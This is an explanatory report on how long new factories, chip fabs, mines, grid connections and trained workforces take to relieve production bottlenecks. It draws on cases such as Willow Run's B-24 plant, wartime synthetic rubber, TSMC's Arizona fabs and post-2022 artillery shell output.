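# How long historical bottlenecks took to relieve: plants, mines, power and trained workers

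## What is a lead time, and why does it matter where the clock starts?

A lead time is the time it takes to make something, measured from a stated starting point to a stated end point. For a factory, mine or power station, the starting point may be a decision, an order, groundbreaking or the discovery of an ore body. The end point is usually the plant's first output or its full output. Lead times matter most when an economy tries to raise production quickly, as the United States did in the Second World War, because new output has to wait for factories, machine tools, mines, power stations and trained workers. They also matter to forecasts of an industrial explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI and robots build more robots and factories, so that physical output grows ever faster. Lead times cap the growth rate of any industry that must first build its own means of production.

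The lead time of a factory has up to five parts. Planning covers the choice of product, site and design. Permits and finance cover the approvals, land agreements and loans needed before work can start. Queue time is how long an order waits before the supplier begins on it. A press that takes four months to make may arrive sixteen months after it is ordered, because the press-maker has a year of earlier orders to fill. Construction time runs from the start of building work until the finished plant first operates. Ramp-up time runs from first output to the planned rate of output, while the staff find faults and learn the job. The parts often overlap, and ramp-up counts towards the lead time only when the stated end point is full output.

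Queue time is easy to miss because nothing happens on the site while it passes. It can be roughly estimated by dividing a manufacturer's unfilled orders by its monthly shipments. Zarnowitz (1973) tracked this ratio for American industry in *Unfilled Orders and Industrial Activity*. Between 1953 and 1966, it stayed between 0.15 and 0.56 months for household goods, clothing and everyday consumer products, or a few days to about two weeks of work. For defence products, it ranged from 8 to more than 17 months. The ratio somewhat overstates the queue because unfilled orders include those already being made.

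The word "queue" also has a looser use. In the United States, a developer who wants to connect a power station to the grid joins an "interconnection queue", in which the grid operator studies what new equipment the connection would need and who should pay for it. In *Queued Up*, a survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) found that the typical project completed in 2024 took 55 months from request to commercial operation, against 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. Those 55 months are a whole lead time, because they include building the plant. The American Public Power Association, reporting the laboratory's July 2026 update, gives a median of well over three years from the request to a signed connection agreement and more than five years from the request to operation, so most of the wait comes before the agreement is signed.

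### When does a shortage end?

Relief time is how long a shortage limits production. It applies to a whole market, and it can be much longer or shorter than the lead time of any one plant.

In an invented example, a country makes 100 industrial pumps a month and suddenly needs 150. A new pump factory would take 24 months from decision to first output, then 6 months to ramp up to 50 pumps a month. But the only firm that makes the factory's casting machines has no spare capacity and needs 12 months to expand before it can start on the order. The factory therefore produces its first pumps in month 36 and reaches full output in month 42, instead of month 30. By then the country is about 1,950 pumps behind, which is 13 months of production at the new rate. The backlog has stopped growing, but new customers will still wait more than a year until someone adds further capacity or other customers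 cancel their orders.

Now suppose that a compressor factory can switch some of its lines to pumps in 8 months and make 30 a month, and that after 5 months engineers find a way to do without the other 20 a month. The shortfall closes in month 8 without a new factory. If the country had also started with 340 spare pumps, no customer would have gone short. Stocks, substitution and conversion (turning an existing plant to a new product) can all relieve a shortage without a new factory, for as long as there is something to draw down or convert.

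During American rearmament, manufacturers' unfilled orders rose from $4 billion to about $74 billion between 1939 and 1942, according to Zarnowitz. The main rise began in the spring of 1940. The backlog of durable goods did not peak until November 1942, some thirty months later, even though monthly shipments of those goods had risen from $1.6 billion to $5.9 billion. The backlog was then equal to about a year's shipments. It fell little before 1944, and cancelled military contracts cut it sharply at the end of the war. These dates only bracket the relief time, because some buyers ordered early for fear of shortages, and an order for delivery in two years counts as unfilled from the day the buyer signs it.

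### Which step is worth hurrying?

Some steps in a project can run at the same time, while others must follow one another. The standard method for calculating how this affects the finishing date comes from *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959), and was developed for the chemical company DuPont. An invented factory with five steps illustrates the method. The clock starts at the decision to build and stops at first output.

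| Step | Must wait for | Normal duration (months) | Shortest possible duration (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | nothing | 6 | 4 |
| Building | design and permits | 12 | 8 |
| Machine tools, order to delivery | design and permits | 18 | 10 |
| Training the workers | design and permits | 9 | 6 |
| Installation and trial runs | building, machine tools and training | 4 | 3 |

The durations add up to 49 months, but the project takes 28 because the building, the machine tools and the training go ahead at the same time once the design is ready. Installation can begin when the slowest of the three is done. The chain through the building takes 6 + 12 + 4 = 22 months, the one through training takes 19, and the one through the machine tools takes 28. The longest chain is the critical path, and its length is the shortest possible duration of the project.

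If the manager pays for night shifts to finish the building two months sooner, first output comes no earlier. The hall just stands empty for eight months instead of six before the machines arrive. Paying the toolmaker to deliver in 12 months instead of 18 brings first output forward to month 22. Even faster delivery would not help, because the building now takes as long as the machines. To save another month, the manager has to pay to speed up both, or shorten the design stage or the installation, which lie on every chain. Kelley and Walker found that, in general, more jobs become critical as planners shorten a project, and each further month saved costs at least as much as the one before.

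Every job also has a limit to how fast anyone can do it, called its "crash duration". With all five steps at that limit, the invented factory still needs 4 + 10 + 3 = 17 months. This is its serial floor, the shortest time a project can take however much money or labour is added, because some steps must wait for others. The floor depends on the sequence of steps. Ordering the machines before the design is complete would lower it, but at the risk of getting the wrong machines. Taking over a vacant factory would remove the building step but save no time here, unless the factory came with usable machines.

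DuPont's first live test of the method was the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, divided into 393 jobs. Only about 10% were critical. Of 156 design and delivery constraints, seven were critical deliveries, and the company's regular schedulers had overlooked three of them. The computer found a schedule two months shorter than the official estimate at no extra cost, and one that saved another two months for 1% more in direct costs. DuPont did not run the project on the new schedule, so these savings were only calculated. The method also assumes there are enough workers. In one case the plan called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to that number made the critical path about 20% longer. In a national production drive, when every site needs the same mechanics, this assumption may well be the more serious limitation.

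The slowest part of the project also determines when a data centre can open today. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) puts construction of the shell at 18 to 24 months in most American markets and the average wait for power at four years. If a developer facing that average wait finishes the shell six months early, the building sits without power for six months longer.

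### Three traps in published durations

Published lead times often start from different events. *AI data centers*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, reports that the largest such sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. This is compatible with a four-year wait for power because Epoch AI starts counting at the first visible land clearing or construction and stops at the first sign of live electrical load. A developer may have requested power long before clearing the land, and a site with one hall running may be far from its full size. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) lists a separate, later milestone in the same database for the day a site reaches one gigawatt.

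A single project can have several durations. In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in Memphis, online over the weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote, in a post that Fortune (2024) quoted. The chip-maker NVIDIA reports the same 122 days, and says that training started 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived. A 122-day project would have started in about the first days of May, but Fortune reports that xAI selected the site only in June. Either the clock started before there was a site, or June was when the choice became public.

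The choice of start date can make little difference to a lead time. Marinship, a wartime shipyard in California, completed its first ship 197 days after the telegram that proposed the yard and 171 days after physical construction began. In other cases, the difference can be large enough to change the conclusion. Historians also give conflicting start dates, even for a plant as well documented as the B Reactor at Hanford, which made plutonium for the wartime atomic bomb project.

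Averages also mislead when they leave out unfinished or abandoned projects. Suppose work on five factories starts on the same day. Four take 2, 3, 4 and 9 years to open, and the fifth never opens. After five years, three factories are open, and their average lead time is 3 years. After ten years, four are open and the average is 4.5 years, which still leaves out the fifth factory.

Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, studied 106,626 construction projects in India and found a median of 2.5 years from announcement to completion. The mean was higher, at about 3.5 years, because one project in ten took ten years or more. These figures cover only the 40% of projects that had been completed. Sponsors had abandoned or shelved 5%, and the firm that collects the data had lost track of 31%. Fernandes and Rigato acknowledge that completed projects may differ from the rest. The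 figures probably understate lead times, because the firm stops following a factory project after 30 months without news, and a project that goes quiet for that long is seldom a fast one.

The American grid figures have the same weakness. Rand and colleagues found that only 19% of the projects that requested a connection between 2000 and 2019 were operating by the end of 2024, so the 55-month figure covers only the minority that were completed. Developers may have withdrawn the others for reasons besides a slow grid, such as a lack of land, permits, equipment, finance or a buyer for the power. In mining, the choice of sample roughly doubles the lead time. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) gives an average of 14 years from discovery to production for mines in operation and an expected figure of nearly 30 years for those yet to open.

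A last mistake is to base expectations on famous fast projects. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, keeps a well-known list of them, which includes the Empire State Building (410 days) and the Pentagon (491 days from the start of construction, which came about two months after the first drawings). He says he chose them because they were quick. Such projects help show what is possible, and so what the minimum time for steps that must happen in sequence might be. But they are poor evidence of what a planner should expect, because nobody keeps a matching list of projects that were hurried just as hard and finished late.

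Fast projects also tend to have an advantage that others could not count on. The Pentagon had the money to go well over budget, costing $63 million instead of the planned $35 million. Musk had heard estimates of 18 to 24 months for a data centre, according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals 'why Memphis' for xAI supercomputer*, and avoided that wait by putting Colossus in a vacant Electrolux factory. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as the more typical figure. One firm can look for an empty factory in good condition, but a hundred firms doing so at once would soon run out of factories and end up waiting for the same suppliers.

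## How long does a new factory take in ordinary times?

In ordinary times, a new factory takes about two years from the decision to build it to its completion. Mayer's *Plant and Equipment Lead Times* (1960), the classic survey of American companies, found an average of 22 months. The first 7 months went to planning, before construction started.

Forty years later, Brooks (2000, often cited under her earlier surname, Koeva) reached almost the same figure in *The Facts About Time-To-Build*, using newspaper and trade journal articles about listed companies' new plants. Construction lead times averaged around two years in most industries. Larger projects generally took no longer than smaller ones, and booms and recessions made no difference. The Indian projects that Fernandes and Rigato studied typically took only a little longer.

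Only 9% of the firms in Brooks's sample delayed or abandoned their projects. That figure may understate the true rate, since a company that tells the press about a plant has usually committed itself to building it. Her finding on booms may not apply to rearmament after 1940, which filled toolmakers' order books for years ahead, as an ordinary boom does not.

Abel and Blanchard (1986), in *Investment and Sales*, estimated how long American manufacturers waited for buildings and machinery between 1958 and 1979. An industrial building took about a year to put up. Machinery took about six months to arrive, an estimate based on the ratio of unfilled orders to shipments. A firm that orders its machines six months before the building is finished can therefore have both in about a year, while one that waits until the building is finished needs about 18 months. The 15 months that Mayer's survey leaves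 for construction fall between these two figures.

The average wait, weighted by each industry's mix of buildings and machines, was between 3.2 and 3.5 quarters in every industry except petroleum, where it was 5.3. Petroleum's was longer because structures made up 83% of its capital, compared with roughly half in most other industries. These are averages over separate purchases, so they are shorter than the time a whole plant takes.

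A whole economy responds more slowly than a single firm. Millar (2005), in *Gestation Lags for Capital, Cash Flows, and Tobin's Q*, estimated that American investment takes at least a year to respond to a change in technology, and that productive capacity can take up to two years more. He counts from the change itself, so the total includes the time firms need to notice it and decide what to do. Montgomery (2006), in *Austrian persistence?*, argued that the time builders take to complete non-residential buildings is too short to explain, on its own, how slowly investment spending responds. In his account, different kinds of capital depend on one another. A new factory, for instance, may lead to orders for warehouses and lorries.

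### How much faster was Tesla's Shanghai factory?

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the usual example of a plant that beat these averages. The company signed its agreement with the city in July 2018, broke ground in January 2019 and began trial production about eight months after that. Trial production is far below full output, however, and Tesla had the advantage of already making the same car, the Model 3, in California.

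A fairer comparison with Tesla's Western factories runs from the public commitment to a site to the first cars for customers or employees. By this measure, Shanghai took about 18 months, from July 2018 to the end of December 2019. The Texas factory took just over 20 months, from July 2020 to April 2022. The factory near Berlin took 28 months, from November 2019 to March 2022. Tesla built most of it under provisional permits and received the final permit less than three weeks before the opening. Shanghai was therefore about ten months faster than Berlin, but only two or three months faster than Texas.

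### How long does a chip factory take?

Chip factories, known as fabs, are among the most complex plants to build, and their construction times are unusually well documented. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) compiled dates for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or a little under two years. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia, with South Korea at 620, Taiwan at 654, China at 701 and the Americas at 736.

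The gap between countries was wider in the 2010s than in the two decades before. In the United States, the average construction time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days to 703, then fell to 642, and China's fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Over the same three decades, the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22 per decade in the United States and rose from 14 to 95 in China. The American average for the 2010s rests on only 22 plants, and a change in the kind of fab could have changed it, so these figures are weak evidence that builders become slower when they get less practice.

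These figures leave out permits and other work before construction, and they stop when production starts. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of advanced chips, has given estimates that include the ramp-up to full output. On its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, or three to five years in total. A new generation of chips takes longer because engineers must first develop the manufacturing process. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Wei put the whole sequence, from development to ramp-up, at five to seven years.

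TSMC can sometimes build faster in Taiwan. Zhang's (2026) Chinese transcript of the company's October 2026 earnings call, *台积电法说会*, records a decision to add another fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, which is less than Wei's minimum for construction alone. TSMC had probably prepared the site beforehand. The fab will also use a process that neighboring plants already run. In the meantime, the company is converting equipment from an older generation of chips to the one in short supply.

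### The Arizona plants

TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States, and chose Phoenix, Arizona. Construction of the first fab began in April 2021, according to Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*, and in December 2022 the company held a ceremony for the arrival of the first production machines, or tools (Taipei Times, 2022). Volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). The building stage therefore took 20 months, about as long as an entire fab takes in Taiwan. Installing the tools, testing them and reaching volume production took nearly two more years.

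| Arizona fab | Construction began | Tools moved in | Volume production | Construction start to volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2021 | December 2022 | last quarter of 2024 | about 3½ years |
| Second | 2022 | second half of 2026 | third quarter of 2027 (planned) | about 5 years |
| Third | April 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | by the end of the decade (planned) | up to about 5½ years |

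The second fab's starting date comes from AppleInsider, and its planned production date from Zhang. For the third fab, the ground-breaking date comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*, the date for the tools from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and the production date from the federal agency NIST. By July 2026, according to Chen, TSMC had also begun preparing the site for a fourth fab.

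The duration of the second fab, apparently the slowest project, is a poor guide to how fast TSMC could have built it. The building was complete in 2025, but the tools arrived only in the second half of 2026. TSMC spent some of that time fitting out the interior, but it was also free to wait. According to Fortune, it originally aimed to start production in 2026, then moved the target to 2027 or 2028. It brought the date forward again when demand for AI chips surged. Asked in July 2026 when further Arizona capacity would open, Wei said the schedule would depend on the market. Published lead times can therefore include months when the owner was in no hurry.

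The stage after the tools arrive seems to be getting shorter. It took nearly two years at the first fab and should take about one at the second, if TSMC keeps to its plan. A year is close to normal, as TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) notes that qualifying the production lines and ramping up can take up to a year once the tools are in place. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC's earlier American venture, WaferTech, took four years to reach normal operations.

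### Why is it slower in the United States?

Exyte, a company that has helped build close to 300 chip factories, puts the time from permitting and design to the first wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, at 38 months in America and 34 in Europe. In a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz contrasted this with a very large factory built in Taiwan in about 20 months. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the Taiwanese figure is for a single plant and its starting point is unclear.

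Permits are the most common explanation, and they can delay the start of a project. An American fab needs many local and federal environmental permits, which are slow and expensive to obtain, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab in April 2025, months earlier than planned, after it obtained an air permit, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). A lack of rules also caused difficulty in some areas. Wei said TSMC ended up establishing 18,000 rules at a cost of $35 million, in a speech covered by The Star's *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025).

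But permits cannot be the whole explanation. VerWey names them as one cause of slow American construction. He measures from the start of construction, though, so earlier approvals cannot account for the nine-month gap between the American and Taiwanese averages in the 2010s. Permits needed during construction could account for some of it. Wei complained that "every step requires a permit", but added that the work after each approval still took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post (2025).

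American fabs take longer partly because their sites do not work around the clock. Exyte gives this as a reason for the delay, along with permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour, or roughly 10,000 people working full time for 20 months. Experience also matters. Blaschitz said that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing contains, because the contractors build fabs every day and do not need the detail. Crews without that practice more often have to wait for instructions or for the previous contractor to finish.

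The equipment stage follows a strict order. According to Tom's Hardware, once the building and its electrical and plumbing systems are complete, crews install the ventilation and other internal systems, check that temperature, pressure and humidity are stable, and only then bring in the production tools. Many tools take only hours or days to install and tune, but a large fab has about 2,000 of them, each with about 50 connections. If the average were five days, a single crew would need 27 years and thirty crews about eleven months. More crews can therefore shorten this step, if they are available. In Arizona, TSMC could not find enough people with the skills to install advanced equipment, and Fortune reports that labour problems led it to postpone full production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025, though volume production began at the end of 2024.

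Taiwanese construction times give a rough estimate of how much of an American fab's lead time is physical work, assuming they reflect what the work itself requires when experienced crews do it at full speed. On that assumption, physical work accounts for about 70% of the American time from the start of construction to production in VerWey's averages for the 2010s, and a little over half in Exyte's figures, which also cover permits and design. The rest is approvals, nights without work, shortages of skilled workers and waiting between contractors. A government in a hurry could in principle remove much of that, but building and installation would still take about 20 months, followed by the one to two years that TSMC allows for ramp-up.

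## How long did wartime factories take to reach volume production?

In the United States during the Second World War, a new bomber factory took roughly a year and a half from ground-breaking to its first aircraft, and about three years to reach full output. Construction was quick, and contractors put up some factories in as little as thirty days, but an aircraft plant then needed tools, drawings and workers who had learned the job.

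Aircraft are the best-documented case of a whole industry expanding in an emergency. *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, puts American output at about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, fewer than half of them military, and at more than 96,000 military aircraft in 1944. Output by weight, which accounts for the shift to heavy bombers, rose 45-fold.

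### The first nine months

President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft on 16 May 1940, six days after Germany invaded France. That was about as many as the United States had built since the Wright brothers' first flight. William Knudsen, who left the presidency of General Motors to run the production drive, warned that it would take two and a half years, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, another chapter of the official history.

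Disputes over contract terms caused the first delay. In late June Congress cut the permitted profit on military aircraft from 12% of cost to 8%, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also feared that a short emergency would leave them with factories nobody needed, so they asked to write off new plants against tax over five years instead of the sixteen to twenty that the law implied. In the 100 days to 20 August, the government ordered only 343 combat aircraft. In early October Congress gave the companies most of what they wanted, nearly four months after the Army's negotiators were ready to start.

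The delay probably set production back by less than four months. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, also from the official history, reports that on 15 August the War Department told manufacturers to start buying tools, materials and equipment before they had contracts. These included jigs, the frames that hold parts in position during assembly, and dies, the shaped blocks that press metal into form. Together such items cost more than the new buildings.

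The big bomber plants started later still. Roosevelt approved two of them in November 1940. A month later, planners concluded that two could not reach the intended rate and decided on four, at Omaha, Tulsa, Kansas City and Fort Worth. The construction contracts date from February and March 1941, nine to ten months after Roosevelt's May 1940 call for more aircraft. American factories made 6,933 military aircraft between the end of June 1940 and 1 April 1941, against a target of 12,899.

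*Expansion of Aircraft Production* cites the finding that none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised after June 1940 had produced a plane when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and that none reached full production before 1943. Late contracts explain this at least as much as slow construction does, though it is often read as proof that factories are slow to build. The contracts for the four bomber plants had been signed only nine or ten months before the attack, while in Mayer's survey an ordinary American factory of the 1950s took 22 months from decision to completion.

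After Pearl Harbor the Army ordered builders to work around the clock and paid the extra cost. Even so, in December 1942 General Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, told his staff that the four plants were running at 20% of capacity or less. They were due to reach full operation in late 1943, more than two and a half years after the contracts.

### What did British and French orders save?

In its first year of war, the United States built most of its aircraft in older plants that had already expanded. Britain and France had paid for much of that expansion. They began ordering American aircraft in the spring of 1938, and in April and May 1940 alone they ordered about 6,000 combat planes. To get the planes sooner, they also paid directly toward larger factories, contributing $72 million by the end of June 1940 and $123 million by February 1941.

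| Date | Floor space in airframe, engine and propeller plants (million square feet) |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1939 | 9.5 |
| 1 January 1940 | 13.1 |
| 1 January 1941 | 25.5 |

British and French money accounted for 6.3 million square feet of factory space at the ten main manufacturers, equivalent to about two-fifths of the growth in the table. It mattered most for engines, which the Air Corps expected to be the bottleneck. Foreign orders raised engine capacity roughly fourfold, mostly before the American programme began in June 1940.

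*Expansion of Aircraft Production* suggests that all this brought the peak of American production forward by as much as a year. This is a historian's judgement rather than a calculation, but the dates make it plausible. Without the foreign orders, the engine-makers would have started their first large expansion in the summer of 1940, during the dispute over profits and tax.

The head start left the Air Corps short of modern aircraft, because Britain had first claim on many of the latest models. At the end of March 1941, the Air Corps' main striking force had 543 combat aircraft, of which only 38 were first-line planes fit for combat. In return, the United States had larger factories and workers who already knew how to build aeroplanes.

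### Willow Run, step by step

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan had no such people. Ford had agreed to build the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft, on a moving assembly line. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of manufacturing, sketched the plan overnight in January 1941 after visiting Consolidated's factory in San Diego. He promised one bomber an hour, while Consolidated was aiming for one a day.

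| Step | Date | Months since ground-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Army sends letters of intent | 21 February 1941 | –2 |
| Ground-breaking | 18 April 1941 | 0 |
| Production of parts under way | November 1941 | 7 |
| First bomber assembled | 15 May 1942 | 13 |
| First bomber from regular production | 10 September 1942 | 17 |
| 31 bombers in a month | January 1943 | 21 |
| 190 bombers in a month | June 1943 | 26 |
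| One bomber every 63 minutes | March 1944 | 35 |

Most of the exact dates come from a *Chronology* of the plant and its surroundings. The start of production and the monthly figures come from *Willow Run's Glory Days*, by Sherman and Shackman. The plant was first planned to supply 100 kits of parts a month for other companies to assemble. After Roosevelt accepted a target of 500 heavy bombers a month in May 1941, planners enlarged it by about 200%, to make 150 kits and 200 complete aircraft a month. The 35 months therefore end at a much higher rate of output than was planned when work on the site began.

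Sources disagree about the date of Willow Run's first bomber. Swopes (2022), in *Willow Run Airplane Plant*, gives 15 May 1942. Business Insider says "Bomber Ship 01" took off that day, but that Ford needed months more to reach even one bomber a month. The *Chronology* gives 10 September, and Ann Arbor District Library's *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987), an anniversary article, also points to early September. Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant* gives 1 October for a plane named "The Spirit of Ypsilanti".

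The May aircraft was probably a one-off, assembled before the line was working, and the September aircraft was probably the first from regular production. Sherman and Shackman count ten months from the start of production in November 1941 to the first B-24 off the line, which fits the September date. The October date has the weakest support and may be the date of a ceremony. September is the safer date for measuring the lead time to first output. Using May would make the lead time four months shorter.

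Sources also disagree about the date of the ground-breaking. The caption of a photograph at The Henry Ford museum, *Edsel Ford, P.E. Martin, and Charles Sorensen Breaking Ground*, gives it as 17 September 1940, four months before Sorensen first sketched the plant. The photograph may show a different site, since Ford agreed that same month to build an aircraft engine factory in Dearborn.

Willow Run's famous rate of one aircraft an hour covers only working hours. The plant made 453 aircraft in 468 working hours, or one every 62 minutes (most accounts say 63). It worked two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, so the rate was about one every 100 minutes if nights and Sundays are included. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* dates this output to April 1944, but another page from the same museum gives March or earlier, as do the *Chronology* and Sherman and Shackman. History of War's *Liberator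 Production Pool* puts the peak at 428 aircraft in August 1944, possibly because of a different counting method. On any of these dates, the plant took about three years to reach full speed.

In August 1943, the Army Air Forces confronted Ford over its repeated failure to meet production schedules. Sorensen later remembered the plant taking two years to reach volume production, and said that it "came through on schedule".

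### Why was the building not enough?

Ford dedicated the plant less than two months after breaking ground. It was far enough along to start production by November 1941, but it lacked tooling. A B-24 had 1,225,000 parts, and Ford needed more than 30,000 metal stamping dies to make them, as many as eight or nine new car models would require. Sherman and Shackman describe 900 people designing the tools night and day, seven days a week. Some machine tools that Ford and its rivals needed were also scarce.

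Ford's engineers needed an accurate drawing of each part before they could design a die for it. Consolidated had drawings for only about 80% of the aircraft, and many contradicted one another. This had mattered little in San Diego, where skilled mechanics adjusted each part until it fitted, but an assembly line staffed by beginners needs identical parts. So Ford redrew the whole bomber, turning about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000.

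Designs also kept changing as air forces learned in combat that a bomber needed more armour, different guns or new radio equipment. Each change could require new dies and a rearranged production line. Manufacturers begged the government to freeze designs, but it could not do so without sending crews up in planes it knew to be inferior. The Army compromised by letting factories build a standard model, which was then flown to a "modification center" where other workers altered it. The first center opened in January 1942, and twenty-eight operated at one time or another. Production figures could therefore include bombers that still needed hundreds of hours of work before they were fit for combat.

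Willow Run also had to wait for worker housing. By early 1942 there were no rooms to rent within fifteen miles of the plant. Federal officials announced a permanent town of 6,000 homes in May 1942, cut it to 2,500 in August, and switched to temporary housing in October. The first dormitories opened in February 1943. In the meantime, state police evicted bomber workers who were camping nearby.

The final rise in output came after employment had peaked. The plant employed 42,506 people in June 1943, when it made 190 bombers. By June 1944, three months after the record, employment had fallen to 28,411. This was partly because Ford had agreed in April 1943 to move some of the work to subcontractors. Learning probably explains the rest, since other factories improved in much the same way. At Boeing's Seattle plant, the labour needed for one B-17 bomber fell from 35,400 hours in January 1943 to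 18,600 a year later, and at Consolidated's San Diego plant the labour for one B-24 fell from 24,800 hours to 14,500. New workers could learn a single task fairly quickly, but learning to work together across a whole plant took longer.

*The Production Record* notes that at Willow Run, Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers because car-making methods were hard to adapt and the company needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected. Experienced companies also ramped up slowly. Nearly every type of American aircraft took more than a year to go from the fifth plane to the five-hundredth.

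A new type needed another two to three years before that, from the start of design to the fifth aircraft, so the two stages together took at least three to four years. A bomber whose design began in the week after Pearl Harbor would have reached its five-hundredth aircraft in 1945 at the earliest. Design work had begun before June 1940 on nearly all the aircraft that the United States built in large numbers during the war.

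People in the industry expected some of these delays at the time. When Knudsen turned to the car-makers for help, Time reported that it would take at least a year, and perhaps 18 months, to build, equip and staff new plants and reach quantity production. USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II* attributes a longer forecast to an auto executive, who expected it to take 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output. Willow Run took 17 months to produce its first regular bomber and another 18 to reach its peak. The match is close enough to be a little suspicious, and because the forecast comes from a much later account, hindsight may have altered it.

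### When did factories stop being the limit?

For aircraft, the shortage of factories lasted until about the end of 1942, some two and a half years after Roosevelt's call. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, it was clear by then that the industry would have enough plant capacity to meet its targets. After 1942 the government authorised only a little over 20% of its wartime total for aircraft plant construction. Deliveries still ran late because poor management and shortages of materials and labour kept companies from getting their plants into full production on time.

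The main worry was machine tools until the end of 1942, and then aluminium and other materials. As the materials shortages eased in the second half of 1943, officials began to fear a shortage of workers, which turned out milder than they had expected. In March 1943 the government's experts disagreed about what was holding up production. The chairman of the Aircraft Production Board blamed management, while the Army Air Forces blamed materials. Both may have been right about different plants. Bad management could also cause materials shortages, for example if a manager hoarded aluminium that other plants needed.

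The country may have built too much factory capacity. Each factory turned out more aircraft per square foot than planners had assumed, and by the end of 1943 there was little doubt that munitions plants had capacity to spare. The government cut the aircraft programme during 1944. The cuts affected Willow Run in September, about six months after the plant reached its full rate. Ford was planning to raise output to 650 bombers a month, but the Army now wanted the larger B-29 for the war against Japan and drastically cut its order.

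A few new plants still made sense late in the war, but they reached volume production no faster than earlier ones. In 1944 the Army Air Forces paid for two factories to relieve a shortage of Merlin engines, accepting that neither could reach full production before 1945. The Higgins factory in New Orleans, also a late project, cost more than $23 million and completed two transport planes before the war ended.

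### Was a simpler product quicker?

Synthetic rubber provides a comparison because its design did not change. In early 1942 Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, cutting the United States off from about nine-tenths of its natural rubber. American companies had made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941. The government had arranged for four small plants in May 1941, and the first, run by Firestone in Akron, Ohio, produced its first bale about eleven months later, on 26 April 1942.

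National output of synthetic rubber reached roughly 22,000 tons in 1942, 230,000 in 1943 and more than 750,000 in 1944. The programme went from its first large plants to volume production in about two years, somewhat faster than the bombers. The companies had agreed on a common recipe for general-purpose rubber, so each new plant could largely copy the last, and a working chemical plant can usually run near its intended rate fairly soon. Unlike the bombers, the rubber did not need frequent changes to meet requests from the front.

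The slowest part of expanding synthetic rubber production was the supply of butadiene, the main ingredient. Plants that made it from petroleum competed with aviation fuel plants for equipment, so in 1943 most butadiene came from grain alcohol. Until the plants were ready, stocks of natural rubber and petrol rationing covered part of the shortfall. US officials extended rationing to the whole country in December 1942, chiefly to save tyres.

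### Artillery shells since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 set off a smaller production drive, for the 155 mm artillery shells that Ukraine and NATO armies use. According to the US Army, American output rose from about 14,000 shells a month before the invasion to 28,000 in October 2023 and 40,000 in the autumn of 2024, nearly tripling in a little over two and a half years. The Army wanted 100,000 a month by the end of 2025.

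New plants were supposed to provide much of the rest. The Army spent $469 million on one in Mesquite, Texas, which had not made any metal shell parts two years after it was built, according to CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026). *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (Peck, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the same watchdog concluded that manufacturing problems were hindering the Army's plans to raise output. Mesquite had a finished building but could not yet make its product, a worse case of the problem at Willow Run.

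Other plants started late. The Army signed a $635 million contract for a new shell complex in Iowa in August 2025, three and a half years after Russia invaded Ukraine (Chambers 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). By then, more time had passed since the invasion than the American aircraft industry had needed to overcome its factory shortage. The contract let work begin before the two sides had settled the final terms, much as the War Department had done with tools in August 1940.

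European figures are harder to compare because officials usually quote capacity, which is what plants could make with full staffing and supplies. The European Commission put the EU's capacity at a million shells a year in January 2024, or about 83,000 a month, though actual output may have been well below that. It aimed to double capacity by the end of 2025.

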